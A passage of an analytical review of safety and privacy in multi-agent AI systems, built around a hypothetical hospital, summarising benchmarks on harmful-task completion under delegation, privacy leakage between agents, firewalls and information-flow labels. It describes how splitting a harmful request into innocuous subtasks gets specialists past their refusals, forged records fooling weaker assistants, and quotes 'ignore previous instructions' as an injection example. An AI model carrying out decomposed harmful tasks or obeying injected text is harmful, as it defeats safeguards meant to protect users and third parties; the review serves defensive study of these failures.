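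In each run, the team either refused at the planning stage, refused after the orchestrator had delegated something, took harmful steps without finishing the task, or completed the harmful task. The outcomes with GPT-4o in the browser were as follows.

| Design | Refused at planning | Refused during execution | Harmful steps, unfinished | Harmful task completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
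| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| One executor, rough plan | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |

Delegation alone did not increase harmful completions here. With one executor, the team completed 5% of harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance. With two specialists, it completed 38%, far too large a rise to be chance. In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction amplified a failure that the single agent already had.

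In one pair of logs, the same model refused a request as a single agent but helped carry it out in a multi-agent system. The user wanted a deceptive email that would extract confidential information from a company. In the multi-agent system, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the recipient, then the subject, then the text, and told another to press "send". The specialist that filled in the text could read it, but the same words would have been unremarkable from a genuine business partner. Only the user's request revealed that the sender was an impostor, and the specialists never saw that request. Each call to a specialist started a new context that contained only the orchestrator's latest instruction.

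Hagag and colleagues describe the specialist teams as both more capable and more vulnerable. The vulnerability is clear, but the gain in capability is only one task, from 39 of 42 ordinary tasks (92.9%) to 40 (95.2%). On these results, a hospital that tested only ordinary work would have no warning that anything had changed.

In coding, every team was less safe than the single agent, including teams with one executor. GPT-4o alone completed 9.4% of the malicious programs, while the star teams completed between 14.4% and 25.6%. Refusals at planning fell from 84.4% to as little as 13.8%, but specialists refused up to 38.8% of the time, which they hardly ever did in the browser. This fits the idea that an agent's refusal depends on seeing the purpose of the task, because an instruction to write part of a program, unlike one to click a button, often describes what the program is for.

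### Topology and shared memory

The safest way to connect four specialists depended on the job. These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Topology | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous topology in the browser and the least dangerous of the three in coding. Hagag and colleagues attribute both results to what the agents could see. Agents in the browser mesh could see the user's goal, so any of them could refuse, while specialists in the star saw only their next action. In the coding chain, a design agent wrote a specification and passed it to a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Software teams normally work this way, and a harmful request that arrives as a specification looks ordinary.

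The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If seeing the goal were enough, the coding mesh should have been about as safe as the single agent, but it completed twice as many harmful tasks. The browser mesh was safer, but it completed only 34 of the 42 ordinary tasks. With Llama 70B, it lost even that safety advantage, completing 36% of the harmful tasks compared with 35% for the star.

Giving agents shared memory tests more directly whether specialists comply only because they cannot see the purpose. If so, they should refuse more once they can see everything their colleagues have done. With GPT-4o in coding, the mesh improved from 20.6% to 15.0% (33 programs to 24, out of 160), but the star got worse, from 17.5% to 23.8%. On the desktop, the star stayed at 9.1% and the mesh rose from 13.6% to 18.2%. In the browser, neither changed by more than two points. Most of these differences are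 small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that shared memory made no reliable difference and did not restore the refusals.

### What the subtasks leave out

One possible reason is that even a full list of subtasks does not capture everything in the original request. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found evidence for this in a different setting, where the user means no harm and the danger comes from what the agent meets on the screen, such as a fake login page. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of 300 such tasks. When GPT-5 acted as orchestrator and Sonnet only operated the screen, the figure rose to 92.7%. It was still about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so GPT-5 was not the main cause of the increase.

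Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but not as part of the team. They gave Sonnet the orchestrator's subtasks for each task as a single list, with no other agents involved. Harm rose from 27.9% with the user's original wording to 79.1% with the list. When they asked Sonnet to infer the user's request from the list and then gave it that reconstructed request, harm was 86.1%.

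Ding and colleagues chose the tasks for their contrast, so the size of the effect means little. Their experiment is still the most convincing evidence for the missing premise, because only the wording changed while the model, the tools and the screen stayed the same. It also suggests why shared memory disappoints, since an agent will not recover the purpose from a log of other agents' clicks if it cannot do so from all the subtasks at once.

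A second test by Ding and colleagues partly explains why orchestrators refused less even though they had read the request. On 80 tasks with a fixed budget of 20 actions, they varied how much work the orchestrator handed over at a time. It refused 5 tasks when it delegated two actions per turn and 15 when it delegated the whole job at once. To delegate the whole job, it had to write down a plan in which the dangerous part was visible.

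GPT-4o's browser orchestrators mostly fit this pattern. They refused at least 90% of harmful tasks when they wrote a plan for one executor and at most 45% when they directed specialists. The exception was the team that worked one action at a time, whose orchestrator still refused 82%. The wording of the prompts may also have affected refusals. The browser orchestrator with specialists had to either choose a specialist and give an instruction or report that the goal was achieved, and its prompt offered no obvious way to decline. The single agent could send the user a message, and it used this option to refuse. Hagag and colleagues did not test whether this difference mattered.

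### Whether better models close the gap

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the browser experiment reacted very differently to the same division of work.

| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% |
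| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any design, and none or almost none of the harmful coding tasks. Better safety training may therefore close much of the gap. But completion rates leave out tasks that a team started and didn't finish, and a harmful action can do damage before the task is complete. When GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed plan for one executor, the team completed 3% of the harmful tasks and took harmful steps in another 25% without finishing them. Working alone, GPT-5.4 completed none and took harmful steps in 3%. Hagag and colleagues say little about this result.

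The researchers do single out the desktop as an exception, because GPT-5.4 completed 5 of the 44 harmful tasks there alone (11.4%) and 7 with simple delegation (15.9%). GPT-4o's count on the same set rose from 2 (4.5%) to 4 (9.1%). Differences of two tasks are too small to show that teams are more dangerous on the desktop, and scoring errors make them even less reliable. Language models judged the outcomes, and after a first round of corrections, a check of a tenth of the remaining logs found discrepancies in 7% of that sample. The researchers corrected those, but the unchecked logs may contain more.

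*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models on the same browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the harmful tasks both alone and in a star. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 0% alone and 5% in a star, with overlapping margins of error. Qwen3-235B went from 17% alone to 36% in a star, a rise of 19 points with a margin of error from 7 to 31. The pattern is the same as in the earlier study, but both studies have the same two lead authors, so this is not an independent replication.

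The first study had no monitors or other dedicated safeguards, and its prompts contained no safety instructions. A real deployment would usually have some of these protections. In *ORBIT*, adding security instructions to the agents' prompts cut Qwen3-235B's rate in the star from 36% to 7%, with no measurable loss on ordinary tasks. This probably overstates the protection, since nobody tried to reword the harmful requests to get past the instructions. Both results also cover only users who ask for something harmful, so they don't show how the same designs perform when an attacker controls a member or hides instructions in a web page.

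### Strong models with weaker assistants

Teams often use a strong model as orchestrator and cheaper ones for the subtasks. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested whether such teams resist deception, which is a different kind of safety from refusal. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and answered 180 questions about fictional facts from a folder of files to which the researchers had added forged records. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a line that every genuine record had.

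One test used a forged note from a supposed senior archivist. Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, and in 20 when the weaker Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 0 cases alone and in 44 with a weaker assistant. With an assistant of the same strength, the numbers of acceptances were 0 and 1. Delegation therefore did harm only when the assistant was weaker. In a test with five forged documents, Opus 5 was again wrong once when it worked alone, but 75 times when it worked with Haiku. Opus 5 always mentioned the suspicious origin when it read the files itself. Haiku's reports mentioned it in 96 of 180 cases, and Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of those 96.

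The title overstates the results. Working alone, Haiku was fooled by the five documents 136 times, so the team was considerably safer than its weakest member. Some forgeries also fooled the strong model when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases, so a weak assistant could make it only slightly less safe there. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate, in Claude Code by removing their access to the files. An orchestrator that can open the file itself might do better.

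### What the hospital could change

The hospital should test both the individual agents and the whole team with harmful requests, and repeat the test whenever it changes the roles, the topology or a model. A good result for one agent does not reliably show that the team is safe. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both looked fairly safe alone, completing about 10% of the harmful tasks, but completed nearly 40% with two specialists.

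It could also have the orchestrator write out the complete plan and judge it before any specialist starts. This precaution would take little effort, but it is not a proven defence, since the evidence for it is 15 refusals against 5 in one experiment. Because later subtasks depend on earlier results, the orchestrator would have to judge the plan again whenever it changed.

The most direct fix is to send the user's purpose with each subtask. If the records agent had been told that the employee wanted to write to his neighbour's employer, it could have refused. But the purpose of an honest request often includes private facts. The literature agent can search for drug interactions without being told that a particular patient has cancer, and the hospital has good reason to withhold that. Withholding such facts limits what an agent can leak, but it also leaves the agent less information for deciding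 whether to refuse.

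## What an agent may tell other agents

The scheduling agent needs some information about the patient to book a treatment room. The orchestrator could send it only a date and duration, or it could forward the patient's whole history, which would disclose his cancer and psychiatric treatment to an agent that manages calendars. The right amount lies somewhere in between, and the hospital needs a standard for deciding how much to share.

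### Four standards for a disclosure

The simplest standard is secrecy, which classifies each fact as confidential or public regardless of who asks. This is too crude for a hospital, because a diagnosis is confidential but still has to reach the oncologist, the pharmacist and the insurer.

Under the need-to-know rule, a recipient may have a fact if their job requires it. Because jobs are broad, this rule can be read too loosely. The scheduling agent, for example, books dialysis as well as chemotherapy, so its job could be said to require every patient's diagnosis.

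Data minimisation allows only the data that a given task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) notes that privacy laws in Europe, the United States and Quebec all contain a version of this principle. In the paper's example, an agent that schedules an appointment needs the patient's name and preferences, but not his diagnoses or social security number.

None of these standards covers whether the task itself is proper. Suppose the laboratory's agent requests the patient's email address to advertise further tests to him. The address is the least information it could request for that task. But the patient gave the hospital his address to hear about appointments, so he would have reason to complain if the hospital shared it for advertising.

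Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, explains his complaint. A disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Patients expect a physician to see their medical data, to take an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), and would object if a bank's loan officer saw the same data. The theory describes every disclosure by five parameters:

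- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, which are the conditions attached to it, such as consent, confidentiality or use for one purpose only.

A change in any one of them can make a proper disclosure improper. The theory can also permit more than data minimisation does. Two oncologists may discuss a difficult case at length, even if a short summary would have been enough, because medicine has long accepted such conversations.

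### One patient, two recipients

In the hospital, the records agent first gives the scheduling agent the information it needs to book the treatment, then gives the insurer's agent the information it needs to decide the claim. In this example, the patient has signed a form that lets the insurer see the evidence for this claim.

| Parameter | To the scheduling agent | To the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
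| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | Records agent, for the hospital | Records agent, for the hospital |
| Recipient | An agent of the same hospital | An agent of another company |
| Type of information | Length of treatment, days when he is unavailable | Diagnosis, drug, dose, the relevant test result |
| Terms of transmission | For this booking, then deleted | For this claim only, under the signed form |

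The insurer's agent is outside the hospital but should receive the diagnosis, because the insurer cannot judge the claim without it. The hospital's scheduling agent should not receive it, since finding a room doesn't require it. A rule that allowed sharing with every agent inside the hospital and none outside would get both cases wrong.

The type of information an agent discloses often depends on its wording. The agent that ruled out "a dialysis day" could have written "not on Monday, Wednesday or Friday" and kept the kidney failure private. Information about one person can also reveal something about another without anyone noticing. For example, a patient's genetic result may show that the patient's sister, who never signed a consent form, probably carries the same mutation.

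The records agent has no direct link to either recipient, so the orchestrator relays both messages and learns their contents. This makes it a recipient too, and the hospital should ask whether the orchestrator needs to read everything it relays.

The terms are the hardest parameter to enforce. If the insurer later uses the test result to price a different policy, the disclosure becomes improper even though the message was the same. Inside its own team, the hospital can delete the scheduling agent's memory after the booking or attach labels that restrict where data may go. Once the data has reached the insurer, the hospital depends on contracts and the law.

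### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues began with a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that contained nothing sensitive. To find out how common such leaks are, they wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work.

Each scenario has a task, a vault of private fields and an allowed set of fields that the task needs. The median vault has 29 fields and the median allowed set has three. Two experts rated every field, and a field entered the allowed set only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the vault and $\mathcal{A}$ for the allowed set, a leak occurs when

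$$\exists\, v \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{A},\ \exists\, C_j:\ \mathrm{sim}(v, \mathrm{content}(C_j)) > 0.72.$$

Here $C_j$ is one of the channels through which data can travel, and $\mathrm{sim}$ scores how closely the channel's content matches the field in meaning. A language model assigns the score, so "the patient is being treated for diabetes" counts as a leak of the diagnosis code. Simple searches for planted markers and standard formats, such as card numbers, supplement this score.

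The benchmark can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. The main experiment covered final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory. It tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model attempted each scenario once as a single agent and once as a pair of agents, one coordinating and the other working. Half of the scenarios had no attacker. The attempts produced 4,979 traces, excluding 21 that were incomplete.

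| Where unneeded private data appeared | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The teams' final outputs leaked less, but their total exposure was higher. In 41.7% of the traces, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues summarise this as output checks missing 41.7% of violations, which understates their result because the figure is a share of all traces. Of the 68.9% of traces with a leak, output checks would miss about 60% ($41.7 / 68.9$).

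Every model leaked more often in internal messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest leak rates, at 3.3% for outputs and 28.1% for messages, and Mistral Large had the highest, at 47.5% and 96.2%. GPT-4o's rate was only 17.2% for outputs but 76.8% for messages. In healthcare, messages leaked in 87.1% of traces. In a smaller test of what agents send to external tools, with 100 scenarios per model, agents passed on sensitive data in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

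*The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that language models leak more personal data to agents than to humans. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to agents' tendency to hand over the full context of a task when they delegate. The models may also be less careful when the reader is a machine.

Attackers made little difference to how often messages leaked. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of traces without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak attacker, who could manipulate outside content, and 66.3% with a strong one, who controlled part of the system. The paper also reports an attack success rate of about 80%, but it counts any leak during an attack as a success, so much of that figure is probably oversharing that would have happened anyway.

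In separate tests without attacks, four popular software frameworks for building agent teams leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 69.3% in the main experiment. The paper attributes the gap to attacks in the main experiment, but that cannot be right if the 69.3% was also measured without attacks. In another subset, chosen to test defences, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%). How much a team leaks, and where, evidently depends a lot on the tasks.

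### Whether an internal message is a harm

A trace counts as leaking if it contains even one unneeded field, so a stray phone number counts the same as a full medical record. The paper's definitions of a leak are also inconsistent, since the formula exempts allowed fields but a table of working definitions treats all vault data in internal messages as unauthorised. If the scoring followed the table, some messages that the task required were counted as leaks.

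El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because their scoring model misses 7.4% of leaks. That claim is too strong, because the model also raises a false alarm on 4.8% of harmless text segments, and one false alarm is enough to mark a whole trace as leaking. The true rates could therefore be lower than reported. Most detections are still sound, as an expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94.

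These disclosures do not necessarily harm a patient. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from a breach of confidentiality, in which data reaches someone with no right to it. Between the two, they place the added risk of having the data in more places. Their benchmark measures breaches of policy. If the records agent tells the scheduling agent about the patient's cancer, and both run on the hospital's servers, no unauthorised person has learned anything yet.

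The risk remains, and its size depends on which agent receives the message. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent gets whatever other agents have told it. Sending the same message to the literature agent would be more dangerous, because that agent reads text from strangers and can send search queries to outside websites. Contextual integrity accounts for this difference between recipients, which a count of leaking messages leaves out.

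The comparison with single agents is also not entirely fair, because the benchmark counts private data as leaked when a second agent receives it, but not when a single agent works with it in its own context. Part of the rise from 43.2% to 68.9% therefore comes from checking more places for leaks. The lower leakage in final outputs should also be interpreted cautiously, since El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured instructions may have caused it.

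The experiment does show that dividing the work between agents did not keep the data apart. The hospital has separate agents partly to keep data apart, and this would mostly have failed with these models if they were left to write their own messages.

The models date from 2024, and every team had just two agents. Evidence on newer systems is mixed. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. The agents leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, and repeating each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. Agents that completed tasks well did not necessarily respect the limits on disclosure.

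*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, reports much lower figures. Under its strongest privacy instructions, messages between agents violated norms at a rate of 9.9%, which fell to 6.4% when the agents had a memory. Memory may not have made the agents more discreet, though, because they sent fewer messages once they could look things up. These benchmarks count violations differently, so they do not show a trend over time, but they suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

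### When permitted facts combine

Checking each message separately can miss a leak that arises only when messages are combined. Suppose the hospital orders a taxi through a taxi firm's agent and tells it that the patient needs to be at entrance C at nine on Tuesday, which the firm needs to know. The hospital also tells anyone who asks that entrance C serves only the chemotherapy clinic on Tuesday mornings. That information isn't about any patient, but the firm can combine it with the booking to infer that the patient is going to the chemotherapy clinic.

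If 2% of the hospital's patients have cancer, someone who knows only one of these facts should put the chance that this man has it at about 2%. Someone who knows both can be almost certain that he does, so the hospital has disclosed his diagnosis even though it never sent it. It could have avoided this by having the taxi stop at the main entrance.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage. It writes the secret as $s^* = g(S^A)$, where $S^A$ is everything the adversary knows and $g$ is the way the adversary combines it. $S^A$ contains the answers the adversary has collected and what it already knew. The hospital can keep a list of its own answers, but it can't see what the taxi firm or the insurer knew beforehand. An insurer with years of past claims can draw conclusions from facts that would be useless to the taxi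 firm.

To measure the danger, Patil and colleagues divided data among agents so that no single agent could reveal the secret. In one example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Together their answers show that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he is probably worried about his heart. The test used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. The adversary received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the results apply to an adversary that already knows what to ask.

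When the defending agents simply reasoned step by step before answering, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Patil and colleagues then tried two defences:

- Each agent estimated what the questioner already knew and what it might do with the answer. This blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions, but success in the harmless scenarios fell to between 53% and 62%, from 65% to 76% with simpler reasoning.
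- The agents pooled their records of past questions and answers and voted, and one vote against was enough to refuse. This blocked 86% to 90%, and 66% to 70% of the harmless scenarios still succeeded.

The vote does better because the agents can see more of the pattern. But it requires them to tell each other what they have disclosed, which data minimisation tries to prevent. An agent can detect a dangerous combination of disclosures only if it has access to all of them. In the hospital, that agent should be the orchestrator, since it already writes to the outside agents. The specialists would then not need to see the pooled record.

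The defenders also started with a list of sensitive fragments. A hospital would have to write that list itself, and it probably wouldn't have thought to include entrance C.

### Filters between agents with different owners

An outside agent can ask for too much information, keep asking and give plausible reasons. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) places one filter on what a user's assistant reads from an outside agent and another on what the assistant learns about the user. The paper tests this design in travel, real estate and insurance, but it is easy to apply to the hospital.

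The incoming filter turns free text into a form with a fixed set of fields. For example, the insurer's agent might write that the claim expires tonight, that the insurer can cover 80% of the cost, and that its reviewers urgently need the complete file.

1. A language model reads the message together with the list of permitted fields, and fills in the form. It might enter a partial approval and a covered share of 0.8. It might also be taken in and add a field for the requested file.
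2. An ordinary program checks each entry. The decision must be one of the listed options, and the share must be a number in the permitted range. The form has no field for requested files, so the program deletes that entry.
3. Some fields, such as names, have to allow free text. The program replaces this text with a neutral identifier. A hotel named "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3", and the program restores the real name when the assistant replies.

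The orchestrator then reads an offer of 80%, without the deadline or the request. The protection doesn't depend on the language model in the first step resisting manipulation, because the program checks the model's output and isn't affected by persuasive language.

The outgoing filter sits between the user's data and the assistant and controls how much private detail the assistant receives. The assistant therefore cannot give away details that the filter withholds.

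1. The assistant requests data from the user's files.
2. A second language model receives the raw data and a set of written rules for this kind of task. It sees neither the assistant's request nor any message from the outside agent, so the outside agent has no way to influence it.
3. It passes on, generalises or removes each item. For a travel booking, a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult", while passport details are removed.
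4. The assistant conducts the conversation with what remains.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the form from harmless sample conversations only, because an attacker's questions might have led it to add fields that no legitimate task needs. It wrote the privacy rules from samples that also included attacks, because harmless conversations alone tend to produce rules that are too permissive.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on ConVerse, a benchmark that some of them had built and that contains 864 attacks. The table shows GPT-5's results for travel planning. The last column shows, for the privacy attacks, the share of the user's requirements that the finished plan covered.

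| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation that succeeded | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The incoming filter protected privacy at least as well as the outgoing one, because an assistant that never reads a request for private data is less likely to send any. Across all three domains, the two filters together cut GPT-5's privacy leaks from 84.7% to 10.2% and successful manipulation from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked in 16.8% of privacy attacks. The rules also worked for users whose conversations had not helped shape them. GPT-5 leaked in 9.1% of attacks on those users, compared with 6.4% of attacks on the others.

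An older approach shares an item in full if it is relevant to the task and withholds it otherwise. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the researchers' own adaptation of this approach, compared with 5.5% for the same attacks against the two filters. The adaptation released even data unrelated to the task in 64.6% of attacks, which suggests that it was a weak version. The argument for sharing only part of an item is still convincing. An insurer may need to know that a patient has a heart condition without needing the rest of his cardiology file, but the older approach can only send the whole file or nothing.

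### Agents that work for different people

The filters protect one assistant that talks to one outside agent. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which several people's agents have to finish a job together. Each agent has its own tools, rules and private files, which the other agents cannot see. The benchmark has 124 tasks in bargaining, bidding, travel, software, medicine and trading. Each task has one version without an attack and four with attacks on cooperation, the integrity of evidence, privacy or authority, which makes 620 scenarios.

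In the ten medical tasks, an attending doctor, a specialist, a pharmacist, an insurance officer and a nurse each have an agent, and the agents must agree on a step in a patient's care. The pharmacist's agent, for example, may report only the drug safety facts that the others need. No model completed more than 40% of the medical scenarios, including those with attacks.

Across all six fields and eight models, 1,152 of 3,743 attacks succeeded (30.8%). Privacy attacks succeeded in 251 of 943 cases (26.6%). Attacks on authority, such as a forged approval, succeeded more often (42.6%).

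The models differed widely in how well they kept private data. These are the results for some of them:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, privacy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.7% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.6% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.2% | 34.7% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 51.6% | 29.8% |

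Opus 4.7 leaked no private information in 106 privacy attacks, but it completed far fewer tasks than it did without an attack. The totals don't show whether it also refused legitimate requests or the attacks disrupted its work in some other way. Qwen3 32B's fairly low leak rate is less reassuring than it seems, because a team that rarely makes progress on its tasks has fewer chances to leak.

Agents can complete a task and still disclose private information. Of the 757 attacked runs in which the agents completed the task, 117 (15.5%) also ended in the harm the attacker wanted. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told other people's agents what was in a private checklist, then finished a code review. Checking only the repaired software would not have revealed the disclosure.

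GPT-5.2 judged which attacks had succeeded. Opus 4.7, as a second judge, gave success rates about three points higher on average and found three leaks by Opus 4.7 itself. Both agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 200 cases, though less well than the experts agreed with each other. The judges counted only harm that followed from an attack, so a good result on WeClawArena does not rule out oversharing when nobody attacks, which AgentLeak also counts.

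WeClawArena did not include filters like those of Abdelnabi and colleagues. Their work leaves open how norms should combine when an assistant deals with several outside parties at once. In the hospital, the orchestrator talks to both the insurer and the laboratory, and each may properly hold facts that the other should not have.

### What filters cost and what they cannot judge

How much a filter reduces task success depends on how much the agents need to share. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a program that removed unneeded private fields from internal messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while successful tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In 50 other scenarios, they prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, and success dropped to between 35% and 65%. Simply instructing agents to respect privacy took less effort but only reduced internal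 leaks from 31% to 29%. Filtering the final output reduced leaks there from 48% to 1% but did not change internal messages.

With the filters between owners, most models covered about as many of the user's requirements as without them, or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered fewer in travel planning (86.7% instead of 90.5%), which could be chance. Each filter adds one call to a language model per turn. But travel, real estate and insurance suit fixed forms, because most of the conversation concerns prices, dates and options from a list. Even so, an insurer's agent might explain that the policy covers the drug only if a kidney specialist agrees in writing. If the form has no field for that condition, the orchestrator will not receive it. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the method to work less well for open-ended collaboration, where more of the content has to stay in free text.

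The most common remaining privacy failure was sharing the right type of information in too much detail. One assistant told an insurer that the user went rock climbing and scuba diving, when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Attacks on data that the task partly needed still succeeded 23.8% of the time. A permitted field can also contain more than its name suggests, as when the records behind "recent claim history" listed particular equipment and amounts.

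The outgoing filter generalises each item separately, so it does not protect against combinations of items. A region, a family structure, a rare allergy and a set of blocked dates may together identify one person. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that coarse facts at least reveal less than exact ones, and that the fixed form limits which facts can appear together. Both points are fair, but neither lets the hospital calculate how much a particular set of facts reveals.

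Filters also cannot tell whether a well-formed statement, such as a genetic result, is true or made in good faith. About three quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded consisted of offers of real, correctly described products that the user did not need. The incoming filter may even make a lie more credible, since it removes odd or pushy phrasing that could have aroused suspicion. The form also does not establish whose agent filled it in, so the counterpart must be verified separately.

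The rules come from examples of what people and assistants did, which may differ from what people would approve of if asked. The outgoing filter is also isolated from the conversation, so it cannot detect when circumstances change. Suppose the insurer refuses the claim and wants proof that a cheaper drug has already failed. The filter passes on "previous treatment unsuccessful", as its rules require, but the appeal needs dates, doses and blood values. The request may be proper, or it may be a pretext for getting more of the file, and the filter cannot distinguish between the two. The clinician should decide which of those details the insurer's agent receives.

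## Tracking sensitive and untrusted information with labels

The hospital's orchestrator has permission to read what the records agent returns and to write to the insurer's agent, and it needs both permissions to do its job. Together they also let it copy a psychiatric note into an insurance claim. No permission check would stop this, because reading the note and writing to the insurer are each allowed.

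Access control determines whether an agent may open a file or use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls it a gate because it only allows or denies access and doesn't control what happens to the data afterwards. This is a bigger problem for a team than for one agent, because once three agents have each reworded a fact from the patient's file, nothing in the text shows where the fact came from.

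Warnings about trust get lost in the same way. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. An attacker has put his own account number on the invoice. The agent is allowed to read invoices and make payments, and it follows the user's plan exactly, but the money goes to the attacker. By Tuesday, the agent's memory holds the account number without any record that it came from an untrusted source.

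Information-flow control attaches a label to data when it enters the system, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks it before the data leaves or triggers an action. Because the label records where the content came from, it still works when an agent has paraphrased a secret so heavily that a filter, which relies on the message's wording, could not recognise it.

### Labels and the rules for combining them

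Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label with two parts. One part is for secrecy, either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The other is for trust, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The hospital has data of all four kinds:

| | Public (L) | Secret (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted (T) | The clinic's opening hours | The patient's record |
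| Untrusted (U) | A web page about a drug | A referral letter that arrived by email |

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "at most as restrictive as", so $L \sqsubseteq H$ and $T \sqsubseteq U$. Untrusted counts as more restrictive because a system can safely do fewer things with untrusted data. One full label is at most as restrictive as another only if this holds for both parts. Some labels therefore have no order between them, such as those of the patient's record and the web page, because the record is more secret but the page is less trusted.

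A lattice is a set of labels, ordered in this way, in which any two labels have a join and a meet. The join, written $\sqcup$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The meet is its mirror image, and the systems below can do without it. If an agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

One secret ingredient makes the whole result secret, and one untrusted ingredient makes it untrusted.

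Two rules from the 1970s govern where labelled data may go. The Bell–LaPadula rule protects secrecy: data may flow only to a destination cleared for data at least that secret. The Biba rule protects trust: data may influence an action only if it is at least as trustworthy as the action requires. Write $C$ for the secrecy part of a label and $I$ for the trust part. A flow from source $s$ to destination $d$ is then proper if

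$$C(s) \sqsubseteq C(d) \quad \text{and} \quad I(s) \sqsubseteq I(d),$$

where $d$'s label is the most restrictive one it accepts. Girrens and Wang put trusted data at the top of their lattice, so their second inequality points the other way, but the rule is the same.

These rules cover data that an agent copies or rewrites. Noninterference is a stronger property that also covers what an outsider can infer. Take two versions of the hospital's data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, for instance in whether a certain patient has kidney failure. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when all the public data are the same. A system has noninterference if

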